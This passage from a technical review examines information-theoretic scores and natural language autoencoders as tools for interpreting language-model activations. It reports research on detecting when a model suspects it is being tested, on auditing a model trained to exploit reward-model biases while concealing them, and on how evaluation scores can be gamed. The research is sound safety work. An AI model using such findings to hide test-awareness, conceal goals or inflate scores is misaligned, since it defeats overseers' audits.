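Barber and Agakov's bound requires a probability q(h|z), but the reconstructor returns only a single vector. The two fit together if the vector is read as the centre of a prediction, with a bell-shaped spread of fixed width σ around it:

log q(h|z) = constant − ‖h − ĥ(z)‖² / 2σ²

Putting this into the bound gives

I(h;z) ≥ constant − (average squared error) / 2σ²

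The constant now includes the entropy of the activations, so reducing the squared error raises the lower bound on the mutual information between activations and descriptions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length one, so only its direction matters. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 minus twice their *cosine*. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Denamganaï (2026) therefore writes the same objective as a cosine in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*.

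Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

Suppose the mechanic's colleague has to guess each battery's voltage, and the voltages have a variance of 1. Guessing the mean for every car gives an average squared error of 1 and an FVE of 0. If the mechanic's notes reduce the error to 0.36, the FVE is 0.64. If the voltages follow a bell curve, the notes must carry at least −½ ln 0.36, or about 0.51 nats. An activation has thousands of numbers that depend on one another in unknown ways, so its FVE can't be converted into nats this simply.

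The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Anthropic's NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training, and FVE grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. For Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

FVE weights information by how much of the activation's variance it accounts for, which may have little to do with how much an auditor cares about it. If a suspicion of being tested accounted for 1% of the variance, describing it perfectly would add at most 0.01. Recent words account for far more. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text, instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. The length limit rules out copying a long document, but not a short quotation that would earn much of the score. Explanations from their standard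 NLA quote little, sharing a run of only 2.8 tokens with the text on average, but a variant that received 12 neighbouring activations instead of one quoted 11.2 tokens.

### Do the descriptions become more informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires a description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. They argue that informative descriptions appear anyway. They built five tests around information that an activation ought to contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation hints at it, and checked whether a reader could recover it from the descriptions. For Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, performance rose with FVE. Some gains were small, such as the Opus NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The share of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat.

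A model that could read the original text would do well on all five tests, as the team acknowledges. Bazzani and Mossing set a harder test, using facts that Qwen3-8B represents but cannot reliably report: the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They asked Qwen for each fact in 32 wordings, giving it either the document or the NLA's descriptions of four to eight activations from the document. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read the descriptions than when it read the document.

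This is close to what the proponents need, since the same reader did worse when given the full text. However, Bazzani and Mossing's warm start used descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model than Qwen, which may have taught the verbalizer to comment on things Qwen would not otherwise mention. The advantage also depends on the reader being weak, since Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate than Qwen when it read the text alone.

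In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every test improved sharply in the first 100 of 500 training iterations. After that, the verbalizer got worse at conveying a book's period and at naming a plausible method behind Qwen's answers to math problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that details that raise the score may displace details that are useful to an auditor but add little to reconstruction. Rising FVE is therefore good evidence of more informative descriptions early in training, but much weaker evidence later.

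### Chalnev's independent version

In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same method but was less impressed by the descriptions. The verbalizer and reconstructor are light adaptations of Qwen3-8B. The verbalizer first trains on about 50,000 examples of answering questions about activations and predicting nearby tokens. It then trains for 4,000 group-relative steps that reward a high cosine between the original and rebuilt activations, with a KL penalty and 128-token descriptions.

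The descriptions were specific enough that when Chalnev rebuilt activations from them and searched a pool of 1,000, the nearest match was the original 95.7% of the time. But they often had the structure right and the details wrong. For a story where Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. The descriptions also left out a lot. Chalnev recorded activations just after the model had read arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 =". When the answer had two digits, a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations, always recovered the first digit, but the description contained it only 52% of the time.

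Chalnev concludes that the method rewards guessing the surrounding text, because text that puts the reconstructor in a similar state scores well whether or not it describes the activation. A verbalizer that can guess a math problem from the activation can also solve it while writing, so a reader can't tell whether the target model had already solved it. Chalnev's setup is smaller than Anthropic's and starts from different examples, so its poor descriptions don't directly show that Anthropic's are poor. But Anthropic's verbalizers are also full language models, so they could add their own reasoning too.

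### Editing a description to change the output

If a description captures something the target model uses, changing the description should make it possible to change the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus normally completes it with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break already mentions rabbits, which suggests that Opus has planned its rhyme before starting the second line.

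The researchers tested this by rewriting the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into vectors, and the researchers added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When they scaled the difference up enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the other completions were garbled. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme.

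The team recognises that a vector built from text full of mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, so it ran a second experiment without that weakness. In it, the user asks for an odd number, while the system prompt includes a formula that rewards even ones. Opus almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the resulting difference vector produced more odd answers than a random vector did. They conclude that the NLA captures a belief that precedes the choice of number. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may react as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The activation would then affect the answer, but it could encode an instruction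 or a leaning towards certain outputs as easily as a belief. The behaviour is also fragile, and the original team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Both experiments test the reconstructor more than the verbalizer. The researchers could have written "the poem will end with rabbit" and "the poem will end with mouse" themselves and taken the difference between the reconstructor's vectors for the two sentences. A successful edit shows that the reconstructor turns English into vectors the model responds to, but it only indirectly supports the claim that the verbalizer's original description was true.

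### Tracing a fault to its training data

The language-switching case is more convincing because the descriptions led to a prediction researchers could check without using the NLA. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user's message reached the word "vodka", the most obvious cue. The model still replied in Russian when researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five conversations, which switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions named the right language long before the model used it and rarely named other foreign languages.

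The pattern led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This is good evidence that NLAs can suggest useful hypotheses, though one success doesn't show how often those hypotheses are wrong. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by other means.

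### Suspecting a test without saying so

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use, so Anthropic wants to know when a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the activations at 50 random tokens of each response from Opus 4.6 and use a language model to check the descriptions for references to being evaluated. They flag a response if at least one description contains such a reference. The language model's judgments matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they checked by hand.

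Nobody can observe what the model suspects, so the team changed three things that should affect it, starting with whether the conversation was a test. The measure flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions (4%), both about designing evaluations. Its flagging rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% in ordinary use of its chatbot.

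In the second manipulation, the researchers changed the activations directly. They took the difference between activations for a prompt saying that the model was being tested and for a matched control prompt, then added or subtracted it while the model worked through six evaluations. The measure rose on all six when they added the difference and fell on all six when they subtracted it. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. For instance, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the changes were within the noise.

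Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. They object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to all three manipulations just as a belief about being tested would. The objection is strongest against the comparison of real and test conversations and against the realistic rewrites, which change the prompt's style along with any suspicion it arouses. The steering vector is harder to dismiss as formatting because it comes from an explicit statement about testing. But steering shows only that the verbalizer mentions testing when researchers have added that idea themselves.

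Chalnev's worry applies here too. Some descriptions name SWE-bench, and a verbalizer copied from Opus 4.6 could recognise the benchmark's format from the activation and supply the name itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues grant that a verbalizer might infer more than the activation contains, but expect this to be limited because it sees one activation instead of the whole conversation. They also recommend the measure only for comparing conditions. On a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail someone, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test.

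### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

The most practical test measures whether NLAs help an investigator find something hidden. Researchers trained the target, a version of Haiku 3.5, on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study lists 52 biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, that are supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded if it discovered that the target knew its odd habits exploited known biases.

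Agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without an NLA won less than 3%. *Sparse autoencoders*, an older tool that splits activations into a limited set of learned components, did not reliably help. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found descriptions of the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The invented study did not appear in the text used to train the NLA.

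The success rate is low in absolute terms, and the setup favoured the NLA in several ways. The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had located the relevant feature. An NLA at two-thirds depth mentioned particular biases but never reward models, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The team had also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence found inside the model, which favours tools that use such evidence. And the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights contained what that model had learned about the study. It might have drawn the connection between chocolate and reward models from those weights instead of from the activation. That would still help an auditor looking for a hidden motive, but it would not show what the model was thinking when it wrote the recipe.

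*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests NLAs on models trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. The researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. On the harder task of detecting a model that narrow training had made broadly misaligned, NLAs did better than a method that uses only the model's outputs, but worse than the best existing tools for comparing two models.

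## The case that mutual information resists manipulation

The usual alternative to an information score is a *model judge*, a language model that rates the quality of a text. Its ratings can reward length, polish or a confident tone instead of quality. Supporters of information scores argue that such scores are harder to cheat. Their argument comes from *peer prediction*, a branch of economics that studies how to pay people for honest answers when nobody can check them.

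Suppose a website pays for restaurant reviews. It can't look up the correct review, but two people who ate at the same restaurant should have noticed some of the same things, so one person's review can be used to check the other's. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proposes paying each person the mutual information between their report and a randomly chosen peer's. It proves that honest reporting then maximises a person's expected pay, whatever the others do. Someone who answers at random earns nothing on average.

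### The data-processing inequality

The proof rests on the *data-processing inequality*. If someone makes a new text Z′ from Z, without any further access to Y, then

I(Y;Z′) ≤ I(Y;Z)

Lying, omitting and exaggerating are all ways of processing what a person knows, so none of them can increase the information in the report.

In the garage example, suppose two mechanics inspect each car separately. The first diagnoses a flat battery when the headlights are dim and a failed starter when they are bright, and is right 80% of the time. The second uses another method and is right 90% of the time. The second mechanic's note is the reference. The table shows the mutual information between the two notes for several strategies the first mechanic could use.

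| What the first mechanic writes | Cars on which the notes agree | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The honest diagnosis | 74% | 0.120 |
| The honest diagnosis, plus the same compliment to the owner every time | 74% | 0.120 |
| The opposite diagnosis on a random fifth of cars | 64% | 0.042 |
| "Battery" for all dim headlights and half of the bright ones | 62% | 0.040 |
| "Battery" on every car | 50% | 0 |
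| The opposite diagnosis on every car | 26% | 0.120 |
| The second mechanic's diagnosis, copied | 100% | 0.693 |

Padding and flattery shouldn't raise the score, because a sentence that appears on every note can't help anyone tell the cars apart. Flattery that changes the content lowers the score. If owners prefer to hear that the battery is at fault, a mechanic who leans towards that diagnosis loses two thirds of the information, whereas a judge who shares the owners' preference might give those notes a higher score.

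The last two rows show cases that the inequality does not rule out. A mechanic who always writes the opposite diagnosis earns full pay, because anyone who knows the habit can reverse it. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no payment scheme that encourages honesty and works without knowing the probabilities in advance can always pay more for honest reports than for ones relabelled in this way. A mechanic who copies the reference earns far more than an honest one. The inequality does not rule this out because copying requires access to the reference.

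*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) points out that measuring information against a peer's report also understates what an honest person knows. The honest note carries 0.193 nats about the fault but only 0.120 about the second mechanic's diagnosis, because that diagnosis is sometimes wrong.

Kong and Schoenebeck describe their payment rule as "wishful thinking", because calculating the payments requires the true probability of every combination of reports. They estimate these probabilities from answers to many similar questions, which is impossible with little data. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) proves that with three or fewer pairs of reports, the only measure of this kind that can be estimated without bias is one that always equals zero. Using a language model avoids the problem by supplying probabilities learned from other data, but the guarantee then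 depends on their accuracy.

### GEM and GRE-bench

Xu and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2024 with GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information. GEM is the log-ratio score described at the start, applied to a candidate text and an independent reference, such as two reviews of the same scientific paper. The reference doesn't have to be correct or even good. Before scoring, another model rewrites and summarises both texts in a standard style, so that a shared writing style doesn't count as shared information. A variant called GEM-S also gives the scoring model the paper's abstract, with and without the candidate, so that matching the paper's topic adds little to a review's score.

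The team first compared the scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.43 for GEM, 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.54 for GPT-4o acting as a judge. They then altered reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference. GPT-4o's ratings rose by 0.10 to 0.19 standard deviations when a model rephrased the reviews or the researchers added meaningless sentences. GEM and GEM-S did not rise significantly under any of these changes. Fictitious reviews based only on the abstract produced the largest difference. GPT-4o rated them 0.72 standard deviations above the real reviews, while GEM scored them 0.19 below and GEM-S 0.57 below.

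The abstract-only result is more convincing. The rewriting step may have removed the meaningless sentences before scoring, so GEM's resistance to padding could come more from this cleaning than from information theory.

GRE-bench uses GEM to rank language models by the reviews they write of the same 300 papers. Larger models tended to do better within each family, and several scored above human reviewers. But when the scorer also received the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the human reviewers ranked first. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models repeat what authors say about their own work, which people leave out. The inequality doesn't protect against this, because the repeated details do help predict another review, even though they aren't the part of a review that takes judgment.

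### Asking whether two texts share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replace log-probabilities with a yes-or-no question. They give a language model two responses and ask whether both come from the same source. The score is

share of true pairs it recognises + share of mismatched pairs it rejects − 1

In the garage example, a colleague could guess that two notes concern the same car whenever they name the same fault. The colleague would guess "same car" for 74% of true pairs and 50% of mismatched ones, and the score is the difference, 0.24. The highest score any guessing rule can reach equals the *total-variation mutual information*, which is half the sum of |p(x,y) − p(x)p(y)| over all pairs of texts. This measure also obeys the data-processing inequality, but it can't exceed 1, whereas ordinary mutual information has no upper limit. Robertson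 and Koyejo extend the proof by McAllester and Stratos to show that this limit makes large values much easier to certify from a sample. Their theorem concerns sample size and doesn't show that a model's guesses are hard to manipulate.

The tests covered ten datasets of translations, summaries and peer reviews. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 30 versions of each response, including faithful, restyled, deliberately misleading and lazy ones. It also answered the same-source question and acted as the judge. The results depended heavily on which question it was asked. On peer reviews, the judge rated the misleading and lazy versions 1.69 standard deviations above the others when it couldn't see the paper under review, while their same-source scores were 1.82 standard deviations below.

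Robertson and Koyejo also report the *area under the curve* (AUC), here the chance that a pair of faithful responses scores above a pair in which one response is misleading or lazy. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Without any attack, the AUC was 0.70 to 0.77 on the nine translation and summary datasets and only 0.54 on peer reviews. Their abstract gives the same 0.70 to 0.77 range as the result under attack, but they tested attacks on only one dataset, summaries of Reddit posts, where the AUC fell from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76. The table also shows how each edit changed the average scores, which are on different scales. The judge in the table could see the original post.

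| Edit | AUC, same-source | AUC, judge | Change in same-source score | Change in log-probability score | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.772 | 0.655 | | | |
| Flip the case of every fifth character | 0.707 | 0.598 | +0.070 | −0.032 | −0.111 |
| Standardise the format and add tags | 0.745 | 0.667 | +0.077 | +0.455 | 0.000 |
| Add a fixed string of X's | 0.759 | 0.649 | +0.029 | +0.201 | −0.064 |
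| Insert short markers throughout | 0.714 | 0.536 | +0.113 | +0.214 | −0.338 |

The same-source question has the better AUCs, which matter for ranking a fixed set of texts. Training depends on the score changes, because it reinforces any edit that raises the score. The judge did better by that standard on this test, since its average score never rose, while the same-source score rose under every edit, though the increase from padding was within the noise.

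Some of these increases may be technically legitimate. The tags and markers were derived from the context, so if two summaries of one post carry the same tag, the tag is real evidence that they share a source. An explainer in training couldn't plant a tag in a fixed reference, so this trick might not work there. But a fixed string of X's carries no information, so the 0.20 rise it produced in the log-probability score must come from an error in the scorer's predictions.

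### Thirty attempts at manipulation

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, using seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They tested whether a score agrees with human ratings, falls when a text loses information, and stays level when a text changes without gaining information. The manipulations included rephrasing the text, adding filler sentences, and rewriting its opinions to be more positive, negative, hedged or extreme. A manipulation counted as successful if it raised the average score significantly.

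They also introduced a version of the total-variation score in which Claude Haiku 4.5 splits the reference into claims and checks which ones the candidate text supports. It does the same with four references from unrelated tasks. The score is the share of the true reference's claims that the candidate supports, minus the average share for the unrelated references.

| Score | Correlation with human ratings, lowest to highest of four datasets | Losses of information missed, of 37 | Successful manipulations, of 30 |
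|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Total variation, whole text | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Total variation, claim by claim | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |

The judges agreed best with people but were by far the easiest to manipulate. The whole-text score passed every test for unwanted increases, but a score that hardly changes would also pass, and this one missed 15 of the 37 losses of information. That objection doesn't apply to the claim-by-claim score, which missed only three, all in texts written from limited context such as a headline or opening paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated such texts higher than the originals on the same three datasets, by up to 1.18 standard deviations.

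The choice of model doesn't explain the difference, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was fooled by 20 manipulations as a judge and by none when it checked claims. Subtracting the score for unrelated references probably helps, because vague praise that seems to support claims in the true reference will tend to support claims in the unrelated ones too, so it raises the final score little. Unlike the baselines in RLP and Markovian training, this subtraction would still have an effect under group-relative training, because the amount subtracted depends on the text that the explainer writes.

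One of GEM's seven failures was on rephrasing, which it had resisted in 2024. *Scoring Rules!* attributes the change to a stronger rephrasing prompt, which let the model reorganise a review as well as polish its language. The increase was only 0.07 standard deviations, against 0.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Still, GEM failed once the attack was slightly freer, which is a reason to be cautious about a pass on any fixed list of attacks.

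### Where the guarantee runs out

The data-processing inequality holds for true mutual information, but a language model's estimate also contains the prior and reading errors described at the start, and a manipulation can exploit either. *Scoring Rules!* shows that if the average score is within ε of the true information for honest texts and for every manipulation under consideration, no manipulation can raise the average score by more than 2ε. The manipulated text's average score is at most ε above its true information. By the data-processing inequality, that information is no greater than the honest text's, which is at most ε above the honest text's average score.

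But ε has to cover the worst manipulation. In the earlier example, the sentence "Both faults are equally common here" scored 0.51 nats but carried no information. So ε was at least 0.51, and the bound would allow an increase of 1.02 nats, more than it takes to identify the fault. Tests on ordinary texts can miss such errors, as with the automatic judge described earlier.

Even with a perfect scorer, the inequality wouldn't rule out all manipulation, because it compares a text with edited versions made by someone who has only that text. An explainer usually has the whole source, so it can add details to its explanation as well as distort it. A mechanic could list the car's colour, mileage and number plate, which would help predict another mechanic's note if that note lists them too. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover an agent that packs in source details regardless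 of their usefulness, and they did not test one.

For the training methods in the previous two sections, the inequality offers less than it does for peer review:

- **Likelihood rewards.** When the scorer can see the question, every trace's true information is zero, so the inequality says only that zero is no greater than zero.
- **Markovian training.** With the question hidden, the inequality does limit the trace to the information in the question, but a bare statement of the answer satisfies this limit as easily as a full derivation.
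- **Natural language autoencoders.** The verbalizer reads the target activation itself, which puts it in the position of the mechanic who copies the reference.

### From fixed edits to training

In these three studies, the researchers manipulated the text with edits they had chosen in advance. None of the studies trained a model to raise the score and then examined what it wrote. *Scoring Rules!* says that models trained against a score may discover new ways to inflate it, and recommends tests in which an adversary searches for them. The results therefore show that some information scores resist familiar tricks better than judges do, but not that the scores would resist manipulation when used as rewards, which is how researchers have attacked judges in other work.

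Two studies use such scores in training, but neither lets a model search freely for high-scoring text. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models answer each mathematics question in turn and treated the last answer as the reference. They trained each model on its own response, making the update smaller when the response had a higher information score. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three benchmarks. Because a high score reduces the update, the method doesn't reward a model for inflating its score.

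In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs, using a log-ratio score from a scorer with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter judge. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the score is robust to optimization. But the pairs came from a fixed collection of answers, so the model could not learn by generating new text and having it scored. Four copies of Llama wrote the answers, and only one had instructions to deceive. The experiment shows that the score usually ranked honest answers above deceptive ones in that collection.

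With a 7-billion-parameter scorer and four participants, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when one participant was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. With a much smaller scorer, honest answers still mostly scored higher, though the results were mixed when three participants were deceptive.

Qiu and colleagues also measured how scores correlated with whether answers were correct. The correlation fell from 0.19 with a scorer of half a billion parameters to −0.04 with 3 billion and −0.16 with 7 billion. It should have risen if better language models estimated the true information more accurately. They explain a similar pattern in detecting deception by noting that a capable scorer can infer much of the answer itself and so relies less on the text it is given. That would move the correlation towards zero, but it doesn't explain why the largest scorer tended to give wrong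 answers higher scores.

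## The case that no information score can certify an explanation

Denamganaï argues that a better scorer would not be enough for NLAs, even though many of the failures described so far come from errors in the scorer's probabilities. A reconstruction score measures whether descriptions distinguish activations from one another, but a person reading a description relies on what its words mean. The paper proves that descriptions can distinguish activations perfectly and still mislead everyone who reads them.

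### Swapping two words

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the user has asked a medical question and −1 if the question is legal. The second is 1 if the model believes what the user has said and −1 if it doubts it. The four possible activations are equally common, and the verbalizer has a message for each. Now suppose the verbalizer swaps "believes" and "doubts" in every message, and the reconstructor swaps them back before processing it.

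| Activation | Original message | Message after the swap | Rebuilt vector, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Medical question, believes the user | Medical question, doubts the user | (0.8, 0.8) |
| (1, −1) | Medical question, doubts the user | Medical question, believes the user | (0.8, −0.8) |
| (−1, 1) | Legal question, believes the user | Legal question, doubts the user | (−0.8, 0.8) |
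| (−1, −1) | Legal question, doubts the user | Legal question, believes the user | (−0.8, −0.8) |

The average squared error is 0.08 both before and after, compared with 2 for always guessing the mean, so the FVE stays at 0.96. The messages also still carry 1.39 nats of information, which is enough to identify the activation. But someone who reads the messages literally goes from always being right about the model's attitude to always being wrong. That person is still right about the topic, so checking the topic against the conversation would not reveal the problem. All 24 ways of assigning the four messages to the four activations have the same FVE, but only one is correct in plain English.

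Denamganaï states this for any relabelling σ that replaces each text with another and never turns two different texts into the same one. Where the old verbalizer wrote z, the new one writes σ(z), and the new reconstructor reverses the change before doing anything else:

new reconstruction = AR(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = AR(z)

AR is the original reconstructor. The rebuilt vector is the same, so every score that compares it with the original activation is the same too.

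### What the three propositions establish

Another of the paper's three propositions says that relabelling the descriptions affects a reader's answers exactly as changing the reader's interpretation of the original descriptions would. Someone who thought "doubts" meant "believes" would make the same mistakes with the original descriptions as an ordinary reader makes with the swapped ones. What a person can learn from a description therefore depends on whether that person and the verbalizer use words in the same way. A reconstruction score doesn't involve the person, so no FVE, however high, guarantees that people will understand the descriptions correctly. If the relabelling were chosen at random, a reader would do no better on average than with an unrelated text.

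The remaining proposition concerns facts that the conversation settles, such as whether the user asked about trademarks. The model computes its activation from the transcript, and the verbalizer writes its description from the activation. By the data-processing inequality,

I(fact; description) ≤ I(fact; activation) ≤ I(fact; transcript)

A description therefore contains no information about these facts that the transcript lacks. But it can make the transcript's information easier for a weak reader to use, which is consistent with Bazzani and Mossing's finding that Qwen answered some questions better from descriptions than from the document.

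The limit doesn't apply to facts about the model's own processing, such as what it plans or intends. These facts depend on the model's weights as well as the transcript, and an activation can carry information about the weights, such as a tendency that fine-tuning has instilled. An auditor could therefore learn something new about them from an NLA's description. But the auditor can't check that description against the transcript, so a swapped pair of words would be hardest to notice here.

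The relabelling argument applies beyond NLAs. Mutual information does not depend on which words carry which meaning, which is why the mechanic who always wrote the opposite diagnosis earned full pay under Kong and Schoenebeck's rule. Nor does a score depend on this if its scorer adapts to the explainer during training. If the scorer instead has fixed weights and reads ordinary English, swapping two words would lower the score because the scorer would misinterpret them. A fixed scorer therefore removes the freedom to relabel, but it ties the words only to its own interpretation of them.

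### Rebuilding one target and choosing between rivals

Relabelling shows that an explanation can score highly even when its words are misleading. Denamganaï also argues that descriptions in plain English might be unreliable because auditors use NLAs differently from how researchers train them. The paper describes both training and auditing as *referential games*, in which a speaker sees a target and sends a message about it to a listener. These games come from the philosopher David Lewis's work on signalling, in which the players' shared convention determines what a signal means.

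In a *generative* game, such as NLA training, the listener tries to rebuild the target from the message, and the score is the distance between the reconstruction and the target. In a *discriminative* game, the listener must pick the right answer from several candidates. An auditor does this when using a description to choose among possible accounts of what the model is doing. Even deciding whether a single claim is true means choosing between the claim and its negation.

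In a discriminative game, the wrong candidates determine what the message has to include. If the mechanic's colleague has to find a car from a note, "the blue van with dim headlights" is enough when all the other vehicles are red saloons. If the colleague has to decide whether the battery is flat or its terminals are corroded, the note helps only if it includes a detail that distinguishes the two. A generative game has no wrong candidates, so a detail is rewarded only if it moves the rebuilt vector closer to the target.

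Denamganaï conjectures that this reward is often tiny for the details an auditor needs. If small changes in text produce small changes in the reconstructor's output, two accounts that differ only in saying "trademark" or "copyright" lead to almost the same vector, whichever is true. Accounts of different conversations differ in many words and lead to vectors that are far apart. Training can therefore teach the verbalizer to single out the right conversation without making each claim about it accurate.

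The conjecture is unproved. In its strongest version, almost no optimal NLA could separate true accounts from close rivals, and Denamganaï thinks this version is probably false. In some data, the true claims will also be the ones that most improve reconstruction. The weaker version fits the paper's experiments. Readers of the descriptions could usually identify the conversation but were poor at picking the true account of it from close rivals.

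Unlike relabelling, this problem should shrink as reconstruction improves. If the activation depends on which account is true, perfect reconstruction requires a different description for each. But current NLAs are far from perfect reconstruction, so their descriptions can still have many missing or incorrect details.

Denamganaï proposes adding a second reward for descriptions that help a listener choose the true account over its rivals. This requires examples where the truth is known, which are easy to produce for the contents of a conversation but not for a model's intentions. A reward for truth alone would not be enough, since "the model is processing text" is true of every activation. Bazzani and Mossing encountered a version of this problem when they used a language model to reward true claims and penalize false ones throughout training. The descriptions became vague and hedged, so they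 confined this reward to a short final phase.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out another limitation of rebuilding a single vector. Two descriptions can imply different ranges of possible activations and still earn the same reward. Suppose one note implies that a battery is equally likely to be 1 volt above or 1 volt below normal. Another implies that it is normal three times in four, and otherwise equally likely to be 2 volts above or 2 volts below. In both cases, the best single guess is the normal voltage and the average squared error is 1. A mechanic scored by squared error therefore gains nothing by telling the colleague which situation applies. A score that used the colleague's probability for each voltage would reward the distinction, so this limitation comes from squared error and doesn't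 affect every information score.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld make an argument that applies even if every word keeps its usual meaning. They distinguish the part of a description that *identifies* an activation from the part that *characterizes* it by stating what it does. In their example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the claim about bad news would not change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only if it changed the rebuilt vector, not merely because the claim was false.

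They contrast this with an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced a component that appeared to represent Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the component had played no part in the answer, replacing it should have changed nothing, so the experiment tested whether the model used it. A reconstruction score doesn't test this. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, and they would score equally if the reconstructor recovered only the idea of Texas, even though only the first shows how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

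The same reasoning applies to information scores in general, because they reward text for distinguishing one case from another. Suppose a note already says that the battery is flat. Adding "a flat battery cannot turn the starter motor" tells the colleague nothing more about which fault this car has, because the sentence is true of every flat battery. A colleague with correct probabilities would give no extra score to that sentence or to the false sentence "a flat battery thickens the fuel". Yet only the true sentence explains why the car will not start. Fixing the scorer's weights doesn't help, since neither sentence changes what a well-informed scorer should predict.

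A characterizing claim can still earn a reward if what it describes varies from case to case. If the model softens bad news only some of the time, and its activations differ when it does, saying so should help the reconstructor. Šekrst and Geld accept that characterizing words can affect reconstruction, and they explicitly present their example of a clause that adds nothing as a limiting case. They argue that the reward depends on where the words move the vector, whether or not those words correctly describe what the activation does.

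When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, the resulting vector changed how often Opus 4.6 chose odd numbers, so at least one characterizing word mattered. Šekrst and Geld reply that a wrong word that produced the same vector would have scored just as well. The evidence about the model came from steering it and observing its answers, a separate test from the reconstruction score.

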